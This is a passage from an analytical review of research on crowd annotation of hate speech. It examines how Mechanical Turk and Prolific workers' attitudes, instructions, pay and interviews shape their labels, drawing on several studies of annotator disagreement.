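The 54 results are not independent, however, because the overall figures combine the two phases and the arithmetic above ties accuracy to flagging. Each worker's accuracy in a phase is also based on only 14 tweets. If every worker had the same true accuracy, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the observed values in phase 1 were 13.6 for men and 15.2 for women. Noise like this usually weakens correlations, so a correlation of −0.607 is surprisingly strong. That is another reason to check for a simple cause such as inattention, which would affect every part of the task.

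### Experts with an outlook of their own

Left-leaning workers might agree with the experts because they recognise misogyny better, or because they and the experts share a view of what it is. Discrimination scores do not show which explanation is right, because they rely on the same expert labels as accuracy.

The expert labels in Study 1 came from three colleagues, one of whom had the final say. The categories drew partly on a legal theory of sex-based vilification by Anjalee de Silva, who co-wrote the paper. This makes the labels consistent and gives them a clear rationale, but it ties them to one school of thought. The paper does not report the experts' own politics or their scores on the questionnaires. A second panel of experts who disagree about how far the law should restrict speech could label the same 140 tweets, to test whether the advantage of left-leaning workers persists.

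Choosing experts from the targeted group would not remove the problem. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a text was about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave higher ratings than members for content about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, and lower ratings for content about Asian people. If members' ratings are the standard, outsiders "over-flag" content about women. In phase 1 of Study 1, however, women flagged more tweets than men, so the direction of the difference apparently depends on the texts, the task or the people recruited.

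### Other studies of annotators' attitudes

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), the best-known earlier study, avoids some of these difficulties through its choice of texts. Sap and colleagues asked politically diverse participants to rate posts that contained anti-Black language, African American English or vulgarity. Participants who were more conservative, or who scored higher on racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Neither random clicking nor a general tendency to flag a lot or a little can produce both results, so the attitude must affect how people judge particular kinds of text. Study 1 has only one kind of target, so a difference in how readily participants flag text in general can look like an effect of attitude.

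Newer analyses model the texts and the annotators together. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language with more than 205,000 labels in total. Its statistical model gives every annotator and every text its own baseline, so a few people who flag everything, or a few extreme texts, are less likely to be mistaken for a group difference. The model also pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, one on hate speech and one on offensive comments, no characteristic of the annotators had a clear effect on its own. Most of the clear effects came from the wording of the texts, such as the number of hateful words.

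Some characteristics did matter in combination with the wording. In the dataset of offensive comments, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Maurer and colleagues report that annotators' attitudes and particular words both played a strong role across all four datasets, but the patterns varied considerably between datasets, and they urge caution about generalising. This is a reason not to expect the correlations from 140 tweets about seven public figures to hold elsewhere. The earlier analysis of the offensive comments found effects of annotators' characteristics, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that these may have disappeared because their model allows for differences between individual annotators.

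*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives more weight to demographics. It found that annotators' ethnicity and gender were consistent causes of polarised labels, where opinion on a text splits into opposing camps. Both findings can be true, because groups may disagree sharply over certain texts and still give similar ratings on average. A single accuracy score for each worker, as in Study 1, would hide such disagreement.

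There is less to compare for personality and moral values. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) describes a dataset of Instagram comments whose annotators completed questionnaires on the Big Five, moral values and several other traits, but it leaves the effect of these traits on the labels to future work. Such data could show whether agreeable and conscientious annotators really label differently, if someone first checks whether a high score on each scale means more or less of the trait.

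## Interviews with nine Mechanical Turk workers

The correlations in Study 1 had several possible explanations, from sexist attitudes to careless clicking. For Study 2, Hettiachchi and colleagues therefore asked nine other workers to label tweets during a video call and explain their decisions. The researchers concluded that task instructions and the need to get paid often outweighed the workers' own views. The interviews are good evidence that workers think about instructions and pay, but much weaker evidence of how often this changes a label.

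### How the interviews worked

The researchers selected workers with the same filters as in Study 1, including an approval rate above 95%, and excluded anyone who had taken part in that study. Workers reserved a time through a short task on Mechanical Turk, then started the interview as a separate task. Each interview lasted about 45 minutes and paid $15, which is equivalent to $20 an hour. The researchers recorded audio and video. Workers could turn their cameras off, but the interviewer's camera stayed on.

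The first half of each interview covered the worker's past crowd work, especially annotation. In the second half, the worker shared their screen, labelled tweets and talked through their decisions. The interviewees mention a stage with two labels and a later one with more detailed instructions, so the tweets and labels were apparently those of Study 1. The paper does not report how many tweets each worker labelled.

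Six of the nine workers were men and three were women. Their ages ranged from under 30 to over 60, and their experience of crowd work from less than a year to more than four. The paper does not report their politics or questionnaire scores, so readers cannot compare, for example, workers with high and low scores for benevolent sexism. About half the quotations come from two women, P-4 and P-8 (the paper numbers its participants), and none come from P-5 or P-7.

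The idea of watching people work comes from *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, for which Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers in India to demonstrate how they did their jobs. They held 118 in-person interviews of one to three hours each, often in the worker's home. They also spent an average of 40 hours a week with a core group of 40 participants, which let them see how crowd work fitted into people's lives. A 45-minute call shows only how someone handles a task the researcher has chosen. Setting the task makes the interviews easier to compare, but the interviewer cannot see whether the worker would normally have accepted it, asked a friend about it or done it while watching television.

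Hettiachchi and colleagues adapted their guiding questions from *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), a study of image annotation based on several weeks of fieldwork at two companies and 24 interviews. Miceli and colleagues asked how annotators make sense of data, what conditions, structures and standards shape this, and who decides which classification fits, and when. In Study 2, Hettiachchi and colleagues asked the same questions about hate speech, but changed "who decides" to "how do crowd workers decide". Miceli and colleagues could put the original question to managers and engineers as well as annotators. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed only workers, so their evidence about what requesters want is limited to workers' beliefs.

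### From transcripts to themes

One author read the transcripts several times and coded them, then refined the codes into broader themes with a second author. The analysis was inductive, meaning the codes came from the transcripts rather than from a theory chosen beforehand. The guiding questions still influenced the analysis. Asking which structures shape workers' judgement assumes that some do, so it is not surprising that structures became a main theme.

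The researchers say they wanted themes that were internally consistent and represented the workers' experiences, rather than "replicability or objective accuracy". Miceli and colleagues describe the thinking behind a related method, in which researchers form data and theories through their dealings with the people they study rather than discovering them. On this view, two analysts could reasonably find different themes in the same transcripts, and making them agree would not make either of them right.

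Other researchers who use thematic analysis do measure agreement between coders. *Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 435 Mechanical Turk workers about privacy. Two researchers coded the written answers, a third independently coded a random sample, and Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.83. Agreement mattered because the paper reported the percentage of workers who raised each concern.

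Hettiachchi and colleagues give no percentages, but they write that workers put instructions first "in most instances" and that financial incentives outweighed personal values "for the majority". These are loose counts, and a count is useful only if someone else could reproduce it. For nine people, a table showing who said what would have been enough to make that possible.

### What the workers counted as hate speech

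Several interviewees reasoned from a concern for free speech. P-3 thought people should be able to say almost anything "as long as it's not threatening", and wanted to be sure that the writer "hates this person" before using the label. P-8 hoped that software trained on her labels would allow some "leeway" for accidental offence. P-9 went further and called the category of hate speech "a thinly veiled attempt at censorship".

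P-4 also favoured free speech, but part of her definition came from earlier jobs. Past tasks had "conditioned" her to expect "implicit or explicit calls to violence", or at least something worse than political incorrectness. The questionnaires in Study 1 did not cover previous tasks and would have missed this influence. Two workers with identical attitudes could label differently because they had worked for different requesters.

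Such a definition is much narrower than that of the experts, who classed only four of their 50 hateful tweets as threats and violent abuse. A worker who flagged only those four would miss 92% of the hateful tweets but still match the experts on 94 of the 140 tweets, or 67%, which is slightly better than the average worker in phase 1.

Other interviewees were more willing to flag tweets. P-1 relied on empathy and did not think he needed to have experienced something himself to judge whether it was wrong. P-6 asked whether a tweet would make somebody uncomfortable, and if so would "err on the side of caution" and call it hate speech. P-4 and P-6 described different labelling thresholds, and a score for political leaning would not reveal their reasons for them.

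Hettiachchi and colleagues conclude that definitions of hate speech depend on geography and culture. This is plausible, but all nine workers were in the United States, so the interviews provide no comparison with other countries. Six of the seven authors worked at Australian universities. If the interviewer was one of them, the workers may have brought up American law because they were talking to a foreigner, and may think about it less when they label alone.

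### Instructions, pay and rejection

All nine workers used Mechanical Turk mainly for the money. Most of those quoted on how they weighed instructions against their own opinions said instructions came first. P-4 said requesters were "not looking for my opinion". P-9 called being subjective "a big no-no", because many requesters refuse to pay for answers on subjective grounds. P-8 copied instructions into a notebook, because ignoring them could lead to a rejected task or no more work from that requester. She followed a requester's rules on hate speech even when she disagreed with them.

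P-1 said he would use his own idea of hate speech if he were simply told to annotate it, but would follow a definition if the instructions included one. If most workers do the same, detailed instructions should reduce the influence of personal attitudes. Study 1 provides little support for this, because the accuracy gap between left-leaning and right-leaning workers widened in phase 2, though the phases also differed in other ways.

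P-4 was uncomfortable with the instructions for phase 1. She would normally have messaged the requester for more guidance, because earlier requesters had told her too little and then rejected her work. The paper is inconsistent about what guidance workers had in phase 1. According to the method section, they had examples in both phases, but the discussion says that specific guidelines and examples were unavailable in phase 1. The authors may only mean guidelines for the five kinds of hate speech. If phase 1 really had no examples, the two phases differed more than the method section suggests.

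Hettiachchi and colleagues describe P-6 as a notable exception to the rule that instructions come first. After more than four years on the platform, he felt he had "a bit of power in the system" and could take his own position. He regarded his experience as part of what requesters were paying for, and he left tasks that conflicted with his values. Returning a task did not lower a worker's approval rate, so he lost only time. Values can therefore affect who labels hateful material as well as how they label it, and the dataset does not record the people who looked at the task and left.

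P-8 is harder to classify because she said she followed rules she disagreed with, but the authors also quote her as someone who put her values first: "Sometimes I get in trouble for it, but I think it's worth it." Both statements could be true if she follows most rules and resists a few. The published quotation leaves out what she said next, so we cannot tell what got her into trouble. Whether she belongs to the "majority" who put incentives before values depends on which statement an analyst counts.

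Experience alone doesn't seem to explain P-8's independence, because P-1 and P-2 had also been on the platform for more than four years and both said they turned to the requester's criteria.

The paper suggests, partly from these remarks, that accurate labelling requires workers to suppress their values. Some interviewees do describe something like this, but the paper reports no moral integrity scores for them, so the interviews cannot show that people with more integrity find it harder.

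### Reading a tweet without its context

All nine workers found the task difficult because they had little context, with no surrounding conversation or information about the sender and recipient. This problem counts as impossibility in Harvey and colleagues' scheme, and it affects careful workers as well as careless ones.

The workers coped in different ways. P-1 and P-4 looked for particular words. P-2 noticed a passage that "jumped out", then reread the tweet to understand it fully. P-8, who rarely used social media, sometimes could not tell whether a term was offensive and looked it up on sites such as Urban Dictionary, where users define slang.

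Scanning for keywords is quick, but a worker who relies on it will tend to flag friendly uses of rude words and miss contempt expressed politely. For example, "Now go and make dinner" contains no word that would stand out. Looking up slang should help workers understand unfamiliar insults, but it takes extra time for the same pay.

P-3 said his answers could also depend on his mood. On a day when he was annoyed at "how sensitive the whole world is", he might choose "non-hate speech". Study 1 measured each worker in a single session, so any effect of his mood would have looked like a lasting difference between him and other workers. He is the only interviewee quoted on this, so such mood effects may be unusual.

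P-4 said that during earlier hate speech tasks, she had needed to leave her computer about every 30 minutes because the material was exhausting, even when she felt emotionally detached from it. She is not quoted as saying that the fatigue changed her labels. Workers took an average of 18 minutes to finish Study 1, so such fatigue is more likely to matter for people who label abuse for hours at a time.

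### One borderline tweet

The paper follows one worker's decision from first reaction to final label, though it does not print the tweet. P-3 first said that the text "doesn't really irritate me", then that it felt like hate speech "just because it feels really aggressive". He would have liked a third label for borderline cases, but this stage of the task offered only "hate speech" and "not hate speech", and he chose "hate speech".

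This decision does not fit well with what P-3 said about hate speech in general. He said that almost anything is acceptable unless it is threatening, and that he needed to be sure the writer hated the target. Yet he flagged this tweet for being aggressive, while doubting that it belonged in the category. Perhaps he read the aggression as a threat, or perhaps his rule reflects his political views more than how he labels tweets. Someone who knew only his general statements would probably have predicted the opposite label.

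The final label also does not record his uncertainty. In a dataset, it would look the same as a label for a rape threat he had flagged without hesitation. Phase 2 would not have solved this, because none of its six options meant "borderline". A confidence scale or an "unsure" button would have preserved the information, but the requester would then have to decide what to do with the unsure answers.

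### What the researcher saw and what the workers said

The interviews produced three kinds of evidence, which the paper presents together under each theme:

| Evidence | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the researcher could see on the screen | P-3 chose "hate speech" for the aggressive tweet | The worker did this during the interview | The reason, and whether the worker would do the same alone |
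| Comments on a particular decision | P-3 said the tweet felt "really aggressive" | The worker noticed this feature and thought it a good reason for the label | Whether this feature produced the label |
| General statements about work | P-9 called being subjective "a big no-no" | The worker believes that some requesters punish subjective answers | How often this belief changes a label |

Screen-sharing is most useful for the first two. An interviewer who sees a worker reopen the instructions can immediately ask what they were looking for. People may still misreport their own reasons, but the comment and the decision concern the same tweet.

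However, most of the published quotations are general statements that an ordinary telephone interview could have produced. For instance, P-8 described using Urban Dictionary, but the paper does not report that the interviewer saw her do it. The quoted remarks about rejection are all general too. They show convincingly that workers know about the risk and see following instructions as a way to reduce it, but the paper describes no case in which a worker wanted to choose one label and chose another for fear of not being paid.

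This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that in many cases structures such as pay and instructions "overshadowed" the workers' individual characteristics. To show that one influence is larger than another, researchers have to measure both. The interviews measured neither, and Study 1 measured only individual characteristics.

The paper doesn't report how each interviewee labelled each tweet, even though they labelled tweets while a researcher recorded them. With these labels, readers could check whether P-6 really flagged more tweets than P-4, whether P-4 flagged any that did not call for violence, and how each compared with the experts. The authors could also have marked the tweets for which a worker reopened the instructions or changed their mind. If they still have the recordings, they could extract much of this now.

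### Labelling while a requester watches

Study 2 took place on Mechanical Turk, so the interviewer was also working for the requester. Some interviewees seem to have treated the interviewer as a customer. P-6 described his experience as "part of what you're paying for", and P-8 said of the labels, "it's whatever you want, you're paying for it". Workers who depend on a requester's approval have a reason to say they take instructions seriously.

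People may also work differently when someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to test for it, of which 12 gave at least some statistically significant evidence. Across eight studies in which people were observed or knew they were being studied, the odds of the measured behaviour were about 21% higher. If half of people would do something anyway, this would raise the share to about 55%. The results varied so much that McCambridge and colleagues do not think the size of the effect can be known with confidence. Nearly all the studies also came from health research.

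Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, combined nine studies and estimated that 15% of participants said a camera had changed their behaviour. Results again varied widely between studies, and people may not notice such changes in themselves. Herath and colleagues suspect that human observers have a stronger effect than cameras, and Study 2 had both a recording and a live observer. They also note that people react most when they know what a study is about, and these workers knew that the interviewer wanted to see how they judged hate speech.

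Being watched probably made the workers more careful. They may have read tweets more slowly and returned to the instructions more often. They may also have been more willing to flag tweets, since few people want to look tolerant of misogyny in front of a stranger. Even slight pressure like this could decide the label of a borderline tweet such as P-3's.

The workers were not simply trying to please, though. P-9 called the requester "my overlord", P-8 admitted to getting into trouble, and P-3 said that his mood could affect his answers. A worker trying to impress a requester would not say these things, so they are more believable than the assurances about following instructions. The researchers could have tested the effect of being watched by asking the same workers to label a similar set of tweets alone, before or after the call.

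### Who agrees to a video call

Hettiachchi and colleagues say they interviewed only nine people because crowd workers are hard to recruit for interviews. They do not report how many people saw the invitation, or how many signed up but did not show up. Participants had to be free at a fixed time and willing to talk to a researcher while sharing their screen.

Many crowd workers have reasons to refuse an interview. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, about 13% of workers worried that someone could identify them, and about a quarter had come across tasks that asked for sensitive information. One had heard of a requester who argued with a worker about a rejection, then found the worker's Facebook account and left harassing comments. A video call reveals a worker's voice and perhaps their face, and a shared screen can reveal much more, so letting workers turn off their cameras addresses only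 part of this concern.

Workers who often ignore instructions are more likely to have their work rejected and to fall below the 95% approval rate required for the interviews, so people who say they follow instructions were bound to be common among those eligible. Study 1 had the same requirement, which makes the two groups more alike but limits what either study can show about crowd workers in general.

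Some differences between the groups remain. A worker with openly hostile views of women might complete an anonymous questionnaire but avoid discussing misogynistic tweets on camera. Someone who clicks through tasks without reading has even less reason to book a 45-minute call and explain each answer. Careless answering could account for some of the correlations in Study 1, but Study 2 was unlikely to include anyone who would describe doing it.

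## Studies that interview the same people who labelled

When the same people label and are interviewed, an interviewer can show two workers a tweet that they labelled differently and ask each of them what they took it to mean. This was not possible in Studies 1 and 2, which used separate samples. If only one worker recognised the tweet as a song lyric, the two disagreed about its meaning, and their attitudes to women may not have affected their labels.

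The interviewer can also compare what people say about their habits with what they did. For example, an interviewer with a few dozen of P-3's labels from an earlier task could have checked how often he broke his own rule about threats and asked him why.

### Reclaimed slurs

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves to show friendship or pride. Moderation software often flags these uses as hate speech. A common remedy is to have members of the group do the labelling, on the assumption that they will recognise a reclaimed use. Chance and colleagues wanted to know whether group members agree with one another.

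The study used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here, the slur against gay men). Each of the 21 annotators picked one slur that people had used against a community they belonged to, and labelled its 100 posts. For every post they answered up to seven questions, including whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech. They answered the reporting question twice, once supposing the post's author belonged to the group and once supposing the author did not.

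Krippendorff's alpha was never higher than 0.33:

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is it aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| What is the main context? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is outside the group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

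Workers in Study 1 were strangers doing a short task for a requester who could reject their work, and their alpha was about 0.15. The annotators in this study had about two weeks, no approval rate to protect and personal knowledge of the words, but they still agreed only a little.

Asking twice whether a post should be reported also gave the annotators some of the context that the workers in Study 2 had missed. According to the published counts, annotators wanted to report 54% of the n-word posts if the author was an outsider and 24% if the author was a member of the group. The shares fell from 56% to 29% for the f-word and from 56% to 41% for the b-word. But agreement stayed low even when all the annotators assumed the same thing about the author, so uncertainty about who was speaking cannot explain most of the disagreement.

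Chance and colleagues did not use crowd workers but recruited annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning, three networks for people in AI research. They gave the annotators no training because they expected them to understand why careful annotation matters. Many dropped out, and 21 of the 54 people who filled in the screening survey finished the labelling, for which they each received a $45 gift card. The researchers then invited 16 annotators to an interview, and seven took part. People who work on AI may have firmer opinions about moderation software than most social media users, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise.

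The paper gives two different splits of the 21 annotators by word. Both assign six people to the n-word, but one assigns six to the f-word and nine to the b-word, and the other reverses those two numbers. The published counts, including blank answers, add up to 900 per question for the b-word and 600 for each of the other words, so nine people must have labelled the b-word posts.

### The "lemonade" tweet

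The best-explained disagreement in the study was over a retweet that said women, referred to by the b-word, "want a lemonade moment so bad", followed by three emojis crying with laughter. Annotators had to choose the slur's context from eight options, such as sarcasm, quotation and sexualisation. After the labelling, one annotator discussed the tweet with someone else who had labelled it, apparently one of the researchers, and they found that they had chosen opposite labels. One had assumed that the tweet was about Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, while the other had thought it was nonsense.

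The two people understood the tweet differently, which in the dataset would look like a dispute about a slur. Someone who knows the album, much of which is about surviving a husband's infidelity, might see a joke about women who want to turn a betrayal into a triumph, while someone who doesn't know it sees an insult and a mention of a drink. Both readers belonged to the group that the slur targets, so recruiting members of that group did not guarantee the knowledge needed to understand the tweet. The case also doesn't fit neatly into Harvey and colleagues' five sources of mismatch, because the tweet had enough context for one reader but not for the other.

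This explanation came from an informal conversation. The scheduled interviews were less suited to finding others like it. They lasted 15 to 30 minutes and had six prepared questions about the interviewee's identity, upbringing and community, their feelings about the word, and their own rules for using it. None of the questions was about a particular post.

### What the seven interviewees said

The two people interviewed about the b-word had grown up hearing it as a misogynistic insult and came across reclaimed uses later, at college and on social media. Knowing both uses made it hard for them to label posts without context. One described lines that seemed to be about women of colour but were written so flatly that "this could be nothing or hate speech".

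All three people interviewed about the f-word compared it with slurs in their native languages. One thought that "any word really" could do harm if the speaker meant it to. A trans interviewee did not use the f-word in a reclaimed way because they felt it was another group's language, belonging more to cisgender gay men. This reveals a problem with the labelling task, which told annotators to suppose that the author was "in-group". The researchers recruited LGBTQIA+ people as one community, so they would count a trans author as in-group, but this interviewee would not. Two annotators could therefore have had different kinds of author in mind when they answered the same question.

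Another remark makes the answers about reporting harder to interpret. One interviewee had lost a Facebook Marketplace account because the word "trans" was in their profile, and distrusted automated moderation run by private companies. Annotators had to decide whether they would want a moderation model to report each post. Someone who finds a post hateful but distrusts the software could reasonably answer "no", and the label would then reflect their opinion of Facebook.

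Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only members of the group should use it. This may help to explain why, in the table, annotators wanted to report about half of the n-word posts if the author was an outsider, but agreed slightly less than chance about which ones. That could happen if people followed blanket rules. If three of the six annotators had reported every post by an outsider and the other three had reported none, alpha would have been about −0.2. The interviewees' rule could lead someone to report every n-word post by an outsider, although a person can think a word unacceptable without wanting software to report it.

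Chance and colleagues could check this, because they have the labels from both interviewees. They do not publish these labels or compare any interviewee's account with that person's answers across the 100 posts. They conclude from the interviews that differences in personal history contribute to the disagreement. This is plausible, but the interviewers asked people how their history had affected their understanding of the word, so interviewees were bound to mention it. To test the idea, the researchers would need to check whether annotators with different histories labelled differently, and two or three interviews per word are too few for that.

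### Rating fairness on Prolific

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) interviewed crowd workers about particular answers. They had 30 people on Prolific rate how fair two short texts were and explain how their own background had affected their view, a procedure they call reflexive annotating. The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

Workers first wrote down their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or harmed them in areas such as work and education. Then they read and rated the two texts. One was a job advertisement for an assistant to senior managers. The employer wanted a "recent graduate with a youthful and energetic attitude" and native English, encouraged women in particular to apply, and described the executive team as male-dominated. The other text was an advertisement for luxury skincare. After rating the texts,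 workers highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair. They gave each passage one or more identity tags, such as "gender" or "class", and typed a short reason. They could also create their own tags.

Workers chose different tags for different texts. Participant 2, a Black woman, used "gender" for the vacancy, whose reference to male executives she found slightly misogynistic, and "ethnicity" for the skincare advertisement, which she thought treated darker skin as inferior. A study that recorded only her demographics would not show which ones she thought relevant to each text. Some workers wrote about their own experience of discrimination, while others imagined someone else's.

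All 30 workers were invited to an hour-long interview, and five accepted. The interviewer chose one to three parts of each person's answers, such as a very short comment or a reason that seemed to contradict a rating, and asked what the worker had been thinking.

Two of the interviews also show a different kind of disagreement from the one over the lemonade tweet. A Black woman, participant 10, thought it was good that the vacancy took account of women. A man of mixed White and Black Caribbean background talked about employers who accept only women, and said, "I can easily put myself in the shoes of someone in that situation", adding that he would be upset. Both were apparently reacting to the sentence that encouraged women to apply. They had understood it but disagreed about whether it was fair. More context would not settle this disagreement, though a note about Beyoncé might well have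 settled the one over the tweet. Arzberger and colleagues do not compare the two interviews, but a researcher could do so to trace a disagreement to its source.

### Brief reasons, odd tags and second thoughts

Many of the written reasons were hard to interpret. Participant 2 highlighted a word in the skincare advertisement and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", which could be praise or criticism. Participant 10 had also left out whether she approved of a passage. In her interview, she explained that she "just didn't write that it's a good thing" because she thought anyone could see that it was.

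The interview showed that participant 10 had a clear opinion and assumed that the reader shared it. From her written reason alone, a researcher might have guessed that she was rushing, had lost interest or had no opinion. Arzberger and colleagues go further and say that such brief reasons often reflected an assumption of shared understanding, but they quote only participant 10 in support. She was explaining her own answer, and what participant 2 thought about the word "exclusive" remains unknown.

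Some tags did not seem to match the reasons workers gave. Participant 21 wrote that people on low incomes might feel excluded by luxury products, but tagged the passage "gender". Arzberger and colleagues suggest that workers sometimes fell back on familiar categories. The mismatch is only partial, because the same comment also says that beauty standards put more pressure on women, a point researchers would miss if they treated the tag as a mistake. She may have tagged the part of her reason that mattered more to her. Researchers who analysed only the tags would miss her point about income.

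Other workers barely took part in the reflection. One man gave only the word "Women" as his reason, and another worker wrote about being willing to work hard, which had nothing to do with fairness. Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as strategic withdrawal, meaning that workers chose not to invest more effort or emotion in a personal and demanding task. They may be right, since some interviewees found the task uncomfortable. One felt guilty about the advantages of being white, and another hesitated to share personal details until she was reassured that Prolific would not pass them on. But the paper quotes no interview with either of the workers it presents as withdrawing, and carelessness would produce the same kind of answers. Only a sixth of the workers agreed to an interview, and those who had already tired of explaining themselves were probably the least likely to agree.

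Reflection also seems to have changed some judgments. Participant 21 rated the vacancy "very fair", but when she went back to explain her view, she wrote that asking for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak the language perfectly. The paper reports no second rating, so we don't know whether she would have lowered hers to "fair" or all the way to "unfair". The interviewers planned to ask people whether they would have liked to change their ratings, but the answers do not appear in the paper. Anyone building a dataset would face an awkward choice between her quick judgment, which is closer to what she would have given in an ordinary labelling task, and her later one, which is closer to what she thinks after some reflection.

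Readers cannot check all of the workers' reasons against the texts, because some workers apparently saw a different version of the skincare advertisement from the one that Arzberger and colleagues published. The version in the paper's appendix contains neither Participant 2's word "exclusive" nor the phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve", which two other reactions concerned. One worker felt good about the phrase because she was unhappy with her skin, and another felt that it called her ugly.

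### How questions about identity can change the answers

The main weakness of the study is the order of the steps. Before rating anything, every worker had listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and thought about the harm and advantages these had brought. A woman who has just written that her gender held back her career may notice the words "male-dominated" in a vacancy that she would otherwise have overlooked. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked about demographics last to avoid this. Arzberger and colleagues chose their order deliberately, writing that the early steps were meant to "prime workers to link identity to value judgments".

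The later steps also encouraged workers to attribute their perceptions to their identity. Workers had to attach identity tags to the passages they highlighted and answer "How did my social identity shape this perception?", which assumes that it did. While deciding aloud which tags applied, one interviewee said, "I presume it's gender. Would age come into it?" She seems to be looking for a suitable answer to a question she had not asked herself before.

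This matters little for finding out what people can say about identity and judgment when someone helps them say it, which is the aim of much of the paper. But Arzberger and colleagues also conclude that the prompts shifted workers away from labels without context and encouraged slower deliberation. These are claims about change, and the study had no group of workers who rated the texts without the prompts, so it cannot show how much of the recorded reasoning would have occurred anyway.

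Some answers are harder than others to attribute to the prompts. One non-binary worker, who called the vacancy misogynist, created a tag for feminist activism, which was not among the options. A tag that a worker invents is better evidence of what they were thinking than one they drag from a list, although even this worker had been told to look for an identity.

Researchers could compare the procedures by randomly assigning workers to three groups. The first would only rate the texts, the second would rate them and give reasons without being prompted about identity, and the third would follow the full procedure. Researchers could then compare the groups' ratings and count how often workers in the second group brought up gender or class. They would need about 64 workers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups' ratings. Even if everyone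 took 32 minutes, paying all three groups £9 an hour would cost less than £1,000 before platform fees.

The study of reclaimed slurs has a milder form of the same problem. Its screening survey asked people about their race, gender and sexuality, and also whether they used the slur themselves and who else should be allowed to use it. The annotators had therefore stated a position on the word before they labelled any posts, and some may have tried to label consistently with that position.

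Asking people for reasons can change their labels, even when the request doesn't mention identity. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version, workers only chose a label, while in another they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers collected 3,500 labels with each version and compared the labels without looking at the pasted sentences. A single worker's label matched the expert label 65% of the time in the plain version and 80% when workers had to give an excerpt. Agreement among workers also rose.

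Having to find evidence probably made people read more carefully, but it may also have driven some careless workers away. Both versions of the task paid five cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have avoided or abandoned the version that looked slower. The form of the request also matters, because in a 2017 study they cite, asking for open-ended explanations did not by itself make workers more accurate.

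For web searches, a change of this kind is an improvement. For hate speech this is less clear, because workers may choose the label that is easier to defend. A worker can support "hate speech" by quoting an insult, but no words in a harmless tweet prove it harmless. Kutlu and colleagues had the same difficulty with irrelevant pages, where no excerpt can show that the rest of the page is irrelevant. They considered asking for excerpts only from relevant pages, but decided against it because workers might then choose "not relevant" to save effort. Asking for reasons only for flagged tweets would give workers the same incentive to flag fewer of them.

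Interviews have the advantage that they cannot affect the labels if they take place after all the labelling is finished. Interviews held during the work can. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes a project on online discussion in which annotators met weekly with a member of the team to discuss the reasons for difficult labels. These feedback sessions were meant to improve the data and make the work less isolating. They may well have done both, but each conversation could also influence the next week's labels and the reasons annotators gave in later sessions.

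### Written reasons compared with interviews

Written reasons are much cheaper than interviews. In the experiment by Kutlu and colleagues, workers who had done at least 20 of the tasks took 29 seconds per page when they had to paste an excerpt and 27 seconds when they did not. Newcomers took longer, and only 8% of workers did 20 or more tasks, though this group supplied about half of the labels. Workers earned five cents per label, so the $15 that Hettiachchi and colleagues paid for one interview would have bought 300 labels with excerpts. Five cents was low pay, about $6 an hour for the experienced workers. Even at several times that rate, a researcher can afford a reason for every label in a study, whereas interviews cover a few people and, at best, a few of their labels.

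Excerpts are also easy to check, since a computer can confirm that the words come from the page. Kutlu and colleagues chose them over typed explanations partly for this reason, because earlier researchers had received a lot of unhelpful text when they let workers write freely. Today, a worker may also have a language model write the explanation. However, an excerpt shows where a worker looked but not how they interpreted what they read. Both readers of the lemonade tweet, for example, could have highlighted the word "lemonade".

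*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses two datasets in which annotators marked the words that supported their labels, and points out that people who choose the same label often mark different words. One dataset has 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts labelled as offensive or not. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the marked words, so the experts agreed fairly well about which comments were offensive and less well about what made them so. The other dataset has 20,000 English posts with three possible labels, and its alpha was lower for the labels (0.42) than for the words (0.49). The values for labels and words are not strictly comparable, because a label applies to a whole post while marking words involves many small choices within it, but they suggest that agreement on labels is a poor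 guide to agreement on reasons.

Typed explanations give more detail about annotators' reasoning. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a description, contradicts it or does neither. Five annotators judged each of 225 statements twice, first against a written caption and later against the photograph that the caption described. Each time they gave a label, a confidence score and a typed explanation. Collecting all three from the same person at the same time avoids the problem with separate-sample designs. An older dataset for this task has that problem, because its labels and explanations came from different people.

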